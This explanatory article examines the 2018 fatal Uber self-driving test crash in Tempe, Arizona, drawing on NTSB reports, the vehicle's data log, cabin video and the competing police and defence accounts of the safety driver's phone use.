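# Safety driver inattention in the 2018 Uber ATG fatal crash in Tempe

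## The crash, the test programme and the safety driver's job

On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. A computer was driving the car while an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over when the computer made a mistake, but she was looking down in the last seconds before the collision.

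The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board calls Vasquez the "vehicle operator", which was Uber's title for the job more commonly called safety driver.

### The night of 18 March

Vasquez began her shift at 7:30 p.m. Her car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. She inspected it, drove it out of the garage and spent about 39 minutes on public roads before the crash, most of them on an 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe.

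Roughly halfway through that drive, the system sounded an alert and disengaged, returning control of the car to her. She took the wheel three seconds later, noted the event on a tablet mounted in the dashboard, and switched the system on again. The computer then drove for a little over 19 minutes, until the impact.

At 9:58 p.m. the car was finishing its second lap, heading north on N. Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, which was both the posted limit and the fastest Uber let its test cars go in Tempe. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg had set out from the landscaped median and was walking east with the bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to use it, although a brick pattern in the median looked much like a footpath. She had crossed most of the roadway when she reached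 the car's lane.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not slow the car for her. Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, until about one second before the collision. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had already slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next intersection. Herzberg died at the scene. Vasquez was unhurt.

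### What Uber was testing

Uber started in 2009 as a ride-hailing company. In 2015 it set up the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in Pittsburgh to develop a self-driving car, and by the time of the crash the division had more than 1,000 employees. The Tempe site ran the test cars and sent back data for improving the software. It had 40 cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. The cars also carried Uber passengers until November 2017, when Uber ATG stopped the rides to concentrate on development.

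The system worked from a detailed map. Staff first drove a car fitted with sensors along each route by hand to record the kerbs, signs, lane markings and traffic lights, and the system would engage only on routes mapped this way. Once engaged, it compared the map with data from a laser scanner on the roof (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. It did all the driving, including changing lanes, overtaking, turning and stopping at lights. Uber kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but let it run at night. Vasquez's loop was one of five test routes in the Tempe area, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

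Driver assistance on an ordinary new car helps a human who is driving. Examples include cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent. However many of these functions a car has, the human remains responsible for driving it and noticing hazards. An automated driving system (ADS), by contrast, does all the driving, at least within set limits of place and weather. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance covers Levels 0 to 2, and automated driving systems cover Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4, a car that needs no human help on its own routes.

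The line between driver assistance and automated driving is less clear in practice than on paper. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, so its driver also spends long stretches just watching. A finished automated driving system (ADS) would not need anyone to watch the road, but an unfinished one will make mistakes, and Uber was testing an unfinished one on public roads. Its safety driver was therefore fully responsible for avoiding a crash while doing almost none of the driving.

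Vasquez's Volvo had both Uber's automated driving system (ADS) and factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's set-up switched off the AEB whenever the ADS was driving. The design made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply, the system relied on the driver to intervene.

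Uber chose that arrangement. Arizona's 2015 executive order on automated vehicles allowed testing with or without a person on board, provided that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Under a second order, which the governor signed on 1 March 2018, companies were to submit a written statement if they tested with nobody in the car. The second order set no special safety conditions for cars with a person inside.

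Minor collisions happened regularly during the programme. Uber ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test car, usually from behind. The test car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. In the other, the safety driver took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. These figures don't measure how often safety drivers prevented a crash by taking over.

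### The four duties

Uber's procedures gave the person in the driver's seat four duties once the system was engaged:

1. Monitor the road and the operation of the ADS.
2. Take control in an emergency and act to avoid a collision.
3. Keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, so as to be able to take over fast.
4. Detect unusual events, on the road or in the system's behaviour, and log them on the tablet.

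The safety driver could end autonomous mode at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing down a red knob on the console. Knowing when to take over was harder. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a staff paper from the investigation's public file, says the safety driver was to step in if the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane, left its route or made any other unsafe manoeuvre. The final report describes a narrower duty in emergencies, when Uber expected the safety driver to intervene only if a collision was imminent, and not merely because the software had misread an object. The two duties can be reconciled, but together they required the safety driver to let some odd behaviour pass and still catch dangerous behaviour within a second or two.

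The fourth duty, logging events, was hard to combine with the first. Uber called this "tagging", and it covered things of interest outside, such as a stopped school bus; actions the ADS should have performed better; and equipment faults. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches, and drivers were to tag as soon as they safely could. If the driver took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a merely odd one, and the driver was to press one if possible. Tagging took little effort, but each tag still required a look away from the road. Uber ATG had removed the second employee from the car the previous autumn, so there was nobody in the passenger seat to do the tagging instead.

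Uber ATG banned hand-held devices at the wheel, and physically using a phone while operating a test car was a firing offence. Investigators saw posters beside the drivers' lounge at the Tempe site repeating the ban for anyone in "the left seat".

Vasquez was paid by the hour and regularly worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, although she started later on the day of the crash. Each shift included a briefing on the latest software and ended with a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes. According to the NTSB staff paper, the safety driver's job description also included acting as a public ambassador for Uber's technology.

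### Training and record

Uber ATG hired Vasquez in June 2017 and trained her that July. The course lasted at least three weeks. The first week, which she took in Tempe, covered company policy and how to handle the car. The second, in Pittsburgh, was mostly practical. On a closed track, trainees met staged hazards, including motorised dummy pedestrians, and instructors taught them to scan for people crossing outside crosswalks. They also learned how to operate the ADS, what its limits were, and how to hold the hovering posture, which Uber said was meant to promote vigilance as well as quick reactions. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test to continue. Vasquez then returned to Tempe to drive the local routes under a mentor, whose approval she needed before she could start work.

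The safety driver's training had covered the hazard she later missed, a pedestrian crossing mid-block. She and other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely came across people doing this while the cars were driving themselves.

Vasquez first learned the passenger-seat job, logging events for a colleague at the wheel, and began working alone on 25 October 2017. By the night of the crash she had driven 234 hours for Uber ATG, 152 of them in autonomous mode, and had completed the Mill Avenue loop 73 times with the system driving. She spent 18 percent of her driving hours, or about 42 hours, on that 11-mile loop.

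Uber ATG had never reprimanded or disciplined the safety driver, no colleague had reported her, and she earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. This record is limited evidence that she was attentive. The bonus was based on professionalism, collaboration and "initiative/ownership", none of which directly measures whether someone is watching the road. The NTSB also found no sign that anyone at Uber had looked at video of her at work before the crash, so a habit of looking away could have gone unnoticed for months. But nothing in the file establishes that she had such a habit before that night.

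### The investigation and its evidence

The NTSB is an independent federal agency, founded in 1967, that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent them. It does not assign fault or legal liability, which left prosecutors and a court to decide guilt in this case, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The board named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed failings at Uber ATG among the contributing factors.

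The crash left more evidence than most road deaths do. The ADS logged what it detected and did throughout the trip, cameras filmed the road and the cabin, and the tablet stored every touch. Tempe police obtained records from the video-streaming services on Vasquez's phone. Four days after the crash, officers returned to N. Mill Avenue at the same hour with the same car, and an officer in dark clothes held a bicycle so they could find out how far away a driver could see the pedestrian. Police also measured how quickly the car could stop on that stretch of road, and Volvo simulated what its own braking system would have done. Investigators interviewed Vasquez, her supervisor and other safety drivers, and collected Uber ATG's training files and policies. They drew on decades of research into how people monitor machines to interpret this evidence.

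Much of the material came from Uber, which was a formal party to the investigation, as were Volvo and Arizona's transport department. This matters little for the car's movements, because the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders had stored much of the same data and investigators found that the two sources agreed. Uber's account of its own management was harder to check. For instance, the company said that managers spot-checked the cabin video, but it could not document how often.

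The board ruled out several simple explanations for Vasquez's failure to see Herzberg. She held a valid licence, knew how the system worked and had had ample time to sleep. Investigators also found no evidence that drink or drugs had impaired her, but this finding is weaker than the others because nobody tested her blood. A police specialist had examined her at the scene and seen no grounds for a test.

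One remaining possible explanation is automation complacency, the research term for poor monitoring of an automated system by the person overseeing it, typically because the system seldom fails. The better the automation works, the more likely that person is to stop watching closely and miss a failure.

Vasquez's job description is not enough to determine whether that describes her or whether she simply broke a rule she knew. She was trained and rested, her job was to watch the road, and she was alone in the car. Other evidence is needed to explain why she was not watching.

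## What the car's data log shows about the automation

Vasquez was in the car to catch mistakes by the automated driving system (ADS). The system's log records its mistake on N. Mill Avenue and its warning to her, both timed to a fraction of a second.

Investigators built a timeline from the logged data and sensor playback that Uber ATG gave them. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a staff paper from the public file, presents the timeline, and the board's final report repeats it with more precise speeds. The Volvo's own recorders stored no data on how Uber's software interpreted the objects around the car, so that part of the record comes only from Uber. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

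The table lists the log's main entries. The software labeled unknown objects "other." The first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
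| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane; software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path; emergency recognised, action suppression begins |
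| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Action suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Safety driver steers, which disengages the ADS |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. In the two seconds before it, the car slowed gently for the right turn, as the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact.

Little of this would have been noticeable from the driver's seat. The tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, and the car held an almost steady speed until a second and a half before impact. Someone watching the road could have seen Herzberg, but would have had no sign that the software was repeatedly relabelling her.

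### Labels and predicted paths

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was the usual behaviour of that kind of object in that place, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along the lane. The tracking history was the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's ran across the road from the median towards the far kerb, and they were the best available clue to where she would be next.

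Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new. The log shows five changes of label for Herzberg, plus several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. With each change, the software lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software registered a new object whose speed it could not determine.

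Without a tracking history, the software predicted an object's path from the goal associated with its label, and no label gave Herzberg the right goal. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A vehicle or bicycle had the goal of moving along its lane. When one of those labels lasted from one reading to the next, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel up the left-hand lane beside the Volvo, although she was walking across it.

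At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled the pedestrian "other", placed her partly in the Volvo's lane and planned to steer round her to the right. She was crossing from the car's left to its right, so this would have taken the Volvo towards the space she was about to enter. The plan suited only a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

Uber's software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

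The car's software could recognise people on foot, but its design did not account for them crossing between intersections. The version that reached the public was simpler. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, reported for Bloomberg that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, and quoted the staff paper's statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

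The NTSB's final report contributes to the confusion by giving two different accounts. In one place it states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The second account fits the design better, since the software classified an object before assigning it a goal, but it does not explain why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle.

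Uber's driver training covered people crossing mid-block, so the company must have known that this happens. The NTSB accepted that recognising objects is difficult for any automated driving system and that an experimental one will get some wrong. But it said Uber should have expected this failure and had other protection in place.

### What the ADS did in an emergency

The software could change speed smoothly in ordinary traffic, but Uber limited how hard it could brake. It could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g. The car itself could manage about 1 g on a good surface. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed a fixed sequence:

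1. It began action suppression, a one-second period in which it withheld braking. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. It gave the driver no alert.
2. If the hazard remained after one second and the car could now avoid it within the two limits, the software braked, up to those limits.
3. If the car could not avoid the collision within the limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact.

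An emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the software could apply. Waiting a second could therefore help only if the object moved away, the software found a path around it, or the hazard was not real. If someone was in the road and stayed in the car's path, the wait made the collision harder to avoid and led to the third step.

In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert then sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, after Vasquez had looked up. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the planned slowdown had started before Vasquez turned the wheel.

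Early accounts differ on some of these details. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which warned that the board would supplement or correct it, said the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. It also said, as quoted by KQED, that "the system is not designed to alert the operator". The final report corrected this because the system did have an alert, though the correction makes almost no difference for Vasquez.

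When the car was about to leave the mapped area, a less urgent problem, the same software sounded an alert before it began to hand over control. It gave no such early warning about a person in the road, because Uber expected the driver to have seen the hazard already.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because an experimental system will sometimes detect a hazard that isn't there, and it did not want its cars making extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Other vehicles already ran into the back of Uber's test cars regularly, and needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying an action could be technically reasonable, but it objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the car with very little protection of its own.

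Uber's stated reason explains why the system suppressed braking better than it explains why no alert sounded 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert would not have made the car swerve or stop. Frequent alerts might have irritated drivers, but the NTSB does not report that Uber made this argument.

The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop in an Emergency* quotes an estimate by a Dr Humphreys that braking in the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph. The page wrongly attributes the decision that braking was needed to Volvo's system, which was off. Humphreys's figure implies an average deceleration of about 6.5 m/s², so the brakes would have had to reach nearly full force almost at once.

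Because Uber limited jerk to 5 m/s³, deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds left when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that braking within Uber's limits from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph. The lower speed might have made a difference to Herzberg, but the car would still have hit her.

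By a similar calculation, the ADS needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph within its limits, and the Volvo was still roughly that far away a little over two seconds before impact. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, it could just about have stopped for her without an emergency arising.

### The Volvo systems Uber switched off

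The XC90's factory-fitted AEB was part of Volvo's City Safety package, which also included a forward collision warning. Uber's set-up switched off both whenever the ADS was driving.

Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to do this. Both companies told investigators that the two systems could not run together, for two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system could easily misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which braking command to follow if Uber's software and Volvo's AEB both sent one.

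Press reports in 2018 gave a different reason for disabling Volvo's AEB. Fortune (2018), summarising the preliminary report, said Uber did so to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, applied that explanation to emergency braking in general while the car was under computer control. According to the final report, Uber introduced action suppression because it worried about false alarms, and switched off Volvo's systems because of clashing radars and brake commands.

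The Claims Journal (2018) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, criticized Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB). David Zuby, its chief research officer, thought Herzberg might have survived if Volvo's system had been able to intervene. The NTSB acknowledged that Uber was responding to a technical difficulty and did not treat the decision as careless in itself, but it criticized Uber for removing a layer of protection without replacing all of that layer's functions. For example, Volvo's AEB would brake to soften a collision it could not prevent, but Uber's software would not.

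With both systems off, the safety driver got no collision warning early enough to act on, although the car relied on her alone for emergency braking.

### What Volvo's systems might have done

Volvo simulated how a standard XC90 would have responded, using the test car's known position and speed. It ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle, based on video from the car's forward-facing cameras. In all 20, the system detected her as a collision risk at 50 metres (164 feet).

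The collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the AEB began braking at 1.4 seconds. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 simulated variations by slowing enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

A driver would have heard a warning 2.5 seconds before the collision, compared with 0.2 seconds in Uber's car, and the brakes would have come on whether or not she reacted. The results don't account for anything she might have done in response to the warning.

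The figure of 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself and had an interest in the outcome. The model assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian function was also meant for speeds of up to 43 mph, and according to the log, the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

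The size of the speed reduction is another reason for doubt. According to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and up to 30 mph for a cyclist. A drop from about 43 mph to under 10 is larger than either. The car was already slowing for the right turn, which may account for some of the difference.

The simulation also represented an ordinary XC90 without Uber's equipment, so it does not show what would have happened if Uber had simply left the AEB on in its test car. In that car, the radars might have interfered with each other and the brake module might have received conflicting commands. Uber would have had to solve those problems to get the AEB's benefit.

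Physical tests give some support to Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course by driving a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across its path. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. These tests are stronger evidence than a simulation with perfect sensors because the car's sensors had to detect a physical object, but the NTSB's summary doesn't give the number of runs or the impact speeds.

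The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) had tested a 2017 Volvo S90 saloon with the same generation of technology. At speeds of up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. Uber's car was travelling 8 mph faster than that before it began to slow.

Automatic braking performance can depend heavily on the details of a test. IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90* ratings, which cover models from 2022 onwards, include a daytime trial in which a child crosses in front of the car. The car avoided a collision at 12 mph, but at 25 mph it slowed by only 12 mph and hit the target. Automatic braking can therefore fall short even at moderate speeds, though the trial is limited direct evidence about the Tempe crash, where the car, the pedestrian and the light were all different.

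A working automatic emergency braking (AEB) system would probably have made the impact much less severe. It could plausibly have prevented the collision too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Uber's re-simulation and the changes after the crash

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed most of the ADS features that had contributed to Herzberg's death.

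| Feature | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal assigned | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
| Object gets a new label | Software ignores its earlier positions | Software keeps using them |
| Emergency detected | Braking withheld for one second | No delay |
| Collision unavoidable | Alert and gradual slowdown | Maximum allowed braking to soften it |
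| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and AEB | Off while the ADS drove | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

To keep Volvo's systems running, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. It also worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority in different circumstances. The obstacles that had justified switching the systems off were real, but the two companies removed them within nine months.

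The higher jerk limit also mattered because at 20 m/s³ the brakes reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in about a third of a second instead of 1.4 seconds. Braking this way for the last 1.2 seconds in Tempe would have cut the impact speed to roughly 24 mph, close to Humphreys's estimate.

NTSB investigators asked Uber how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that it detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the collision.

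The successful replay suggests that the sensors had captured enough information in March and that the software had failed to use it. It is weaker evidence of how good the new software was, because Uber tested its own product on a crash whose details it already knew. The September version also contained changes besides those in the table, so the result can't show which of them made the difference. A single replay also doesn't show how often the new software would brake for objects that weren't there.

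Uber had introduced action suppression because of false alarms. It removed the delay in stages, first shortening it to less than a second and testing the effect, then dropping it altogether. The company told the NTSB that hard braking for false hazards had not increased. At the time, though, its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where stopping distance is about a third of what it is at 45 mph. The result does not establish that Uber could have removed the delay safely at the speeds of its Tempe tests.

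The staff paper says Uber had planned some of the technical and operational changes before the crash as part of normal development, but it does not say which ones or when they would have reached the cars in Tempe.

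## What video, phone and tablet records show about the safety driver

The software gave no useful warning, so Vasquez could see Herzberg in time only if she was already looking at the road. Uber had fitted the Volvo with a fleet-monitoring unit whose three cameras faced forward, back and into the cabin. The NTSB and the Tempe police both reviewed the cabin footage and timed Vasquez's glances.

### The cabin video

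About 15 minutes before the drive began, while the car was in Uber's garage, the camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack. She put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Before the car reached a public road, she appeared several times to look at and handle something in the same place. NTSB investigators later found a slot there that could hold a phone steady and easy to see from the driver's seat, but the video does not show whether hers was in it.

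The car was stopped in traffic for 7.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads. During the other 31.5 minutes, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the section of N. Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

In about the last three minutes before impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The last look began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

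At 45 mph, a car covers 66 feet every second. The table uses that speed to convert some of Vasquez's looks into distance. The average length of a look comes from *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a Wired article that draws on interviews with her and on the investigation files.

| Look towards the console | Length | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.56 seconds | 170 feet |
| Last before impact | About 5 seconds | 330 feet |
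| Longest in the last three minutes | 6.9 seconds | 455 feet |
| Longest of the trip | 26.5 seconds | 1,750 feet |

The last figure may be too high, because the car may have been going only 35 mph for part of the 26.5 seconds on the first lap. On the second lap it went 35 mph until about ten seconds before impact, when it reached a higher speed limit. Even at 35 mph, it would have covered about 1,360 feet in 26.5 seconds, more than a quarter of a mile.

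Based on the speeds in its log, the car traveled about 325 feet during Vasquez's last look down and was about 60 feet from Herzberg when Vasquez looked up. Herzberg was almost certainly in the road before that look began, because the ADS placed her about 10 feet out from the median only 0.4 seconds after it began, which is too little time to walk that far.

### The police count

Tempe police detective Kasey Marsland told the grand jury that he had seen Vasquez look towards her right knee at least 166 times in the cabin footage, according to *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter in which her defence lawyers asked prosecutors to drop the case. He also testified that she sometimes smiled or laughed while looking there. According to *Police*, a Courthouse News report on the police file, her eyes were off the road for almost seven of the nearly 22 minutes the car was moving.

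| | NTSB | Tempe police |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time measured | 31.5 minutes | 21 minutes 48 seconds |
| Time spent looking down | About 10 minutes 40 seconds | 6 minutes 47 seconds |
| Share of driving time | 34 percent | 31 percent |
| Start of last look | 6 seconds before impact | 5.8 seconds before impact |
| End of last look | About 1 second before impact | 0.5 seconds before impact |

The two totals differ mainly because the police measured a period almost ten minutes shorter. As shares of the time measured, they are close, which makes it less likely that either set of investigators badly misjudged where she was looking.

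The counts also suggest that the final minutes were typical of the drive. The police figure averages 7.6 looks down a minute, or about one every eight seconds. The NTSB counted 23 in just under three minutes, which is almost the same rate. Vasquez had been looking back and forth between the road and the console for most of the trip, and Herzberg crossed during one of the longer looks down.

The disagreement about when Vasquez's eyes returned to the road after her last look is harder to explain, since both sides watched the same recording and put the start of that look within a fifth of a second of each other. Sperling (2018) used the police figure of half a second in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, as did other early press reports. At the speed the car was going by then, it travelled about 30 feet in half a second. By either figure, Vasquez moved the wheel within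 a second of looking up, too late to change the outcome.

According to Courthouse News, police noted that the safety driver's hands, which she was supposed to keep hovering above the wheel, were not visible in the video.

### The phones and the streaming record

Two nights after the crash, police went to a motel in Tucson to seize Vasquez's phones. According to Wired, she first told them that only her work phone had been in the car, but then handed over two phones, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a metallic one. Data from the phones showed no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash.

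Police then sent search warrants to three streaming services. Netflix and YouTube found no activity in the hours around the crash. Hulu replied in late May that Vasquez's personal phone had streamed *The Voice*, a televised singing contest, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The car entered public roads at about 9:19 and hit Herzberg at 9:58, so the show was streaming for the whole drive.

This record is strong evidence that the phone was in use, but it can't show whether anyone was watching the screen, because Hulu would have logged the same stream from a phone lying face down on a seat.

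In a passage that the defence quotes, Marsland concluded that the safety driver was "likely" focused on the show, citing the Hulu record and the video of her taking a phone from her bag "at around the time" the streaming began. The timing is weaker support than he suggested, because by the NTSB's timings she put the phone in the console at about 9:04 or earlier, at least ten minutes before the stream started.

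Some press reports were as cautious as the detective. Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* (2018) said the data "suggests" that the driver was streaming the show. The NTSB went further, saying in its statement of probable cause that her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. Its evidence was that she had put a phone in the console, kept looking towards it and had a show streaming on her account. No recording shows an image on a screen in front of her.

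### The tablet log and her own statements

Vasquez gave several accounts in the weeks after the crash. She told the emergency dispatcher that a cyclist had "shot out in the street" and later told an officer that she saw Herzberg only "right at impact". According to Phoenix New Times, she also told police that her personal and work phones were both in the car but that she had not been using them.

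In mid-April 2018 the safety driver spoke to NTSB investigators for three hours, with her lawyer and an Uber lawyer present. She said that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and that her work phone was on the passenger seat. She also said that she had been interacting with the tablet moments before the crash.

Data from the tablet contradict Vasquez's claim that she was interacting with it. Uber gave investigators a log and a video that together covered everything the tablet displayed and every touch. Vasquez did not touch the tablet after she switched the ADS back on, 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash, and nothing it displayed in that time required her to.

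She could still have been looking at the tablet's route map without touching the screen, but this seems unlikely. The slot in the console was just below the tablet, so someone watching the video could mistake a look at one for a look at the other. However, the NTSB placed her gaze at the bottom of the console and the police placed it near her right knee, both lower than the screen. She had also driven the loop more than 70 times, so she probably had little reason to study a map of it for 26.5 seconds.

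The Hulu record contradicts her statement that she had not used either phone, at least in the sense that her personal phone was playing a show. The record alone does not disprove that the phone was in her purse, since she could have started the show, put the phone away and listened through the car's speakers.

### The defence's account

After the indictment, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that she was looking at her work phone because her job required it, and that the show was only playing in the background. They did not dispute that she had looked down often.

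Kratter and Morrison first distinguish the two phones by their cases. The work phone, an LG Stylo 2 Plus, had a black case, and the personal one, an LG Stylo 3 Plus, had a bright gold case. The detective himself noted that the phone the driver took out at the start of the shift was black. They say the video shows her putting that phone down by her right knee.

Police found the Hulu app only on the gold phone, and Hulu's record listed that phone's model number for the streaming device. The only video app they found on the black phone was YouTube, and the company had reported no activity. If the phone in the console was the black one, it was not playing *The Voice*.

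As further support, the lawyers cite cabin video from the minutes after the crash. They say it shows Vasquez turning to her right, picking up the gold phone from what appears to be the front passenger seat, and making a call on it. The gold phone's call records match the video.

They say she was listening to the show through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed, and cite a company document as proof. In their 2022 letter, they add that Uber encouraged safety drivers to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to avoid becoming complacent.

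Kratter and Morrison say Vasquez kept looking at the work phone because Uber required safety drivers to follow messages on Slack, a workplace chat application, throughout their shifts. Headquarters and all the drivers on the road used it to exchange messages. A driver who did not respond promptly could expect a reprimand, and repeated failures could lead to dismissal. On this account, Vasquez was doing her job when she looked down, and what Uber had told its drivers about the car's safety systems gave her reason to think this was safe.

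Police found no Slack messages on the phones. The lawyers respond in a footnote that Slack was on both phones and that they believe the 2018 version of the police's extraction software could not detect Slack messages.

In the reply that the lawyers quote, prosecutors did not contest the details. They called the argument an "alternative account" that Vasquez was free to present at trial, and said they had no duty to put every such theory before a grand jury. No trial followed because she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. The NTSB did not weigh the argument either, because it had adopted its report before the indictment.

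### Watching the show or reading messages

The accounts put the two phones in different places.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB, April 2018 | In her purse | On the passenger seat |
| Police theory | In the console, showing *The Voice* | – |
| Defence | On the passenger seat, playing sound | In the console, showing Slack |

The defence's strongest argument is about which phone was which. Anyone with access to the video could check the colour of a phone case, and the detective's own notes support the defence on this point. The camera also could not see the bottom of the console, which leaves a gap in the evidence against Vasquez on the point the defence disputes. She could in principle have swapped the phones after the garage footage, but the gold phone's position after the crash is some evidence that she did not.

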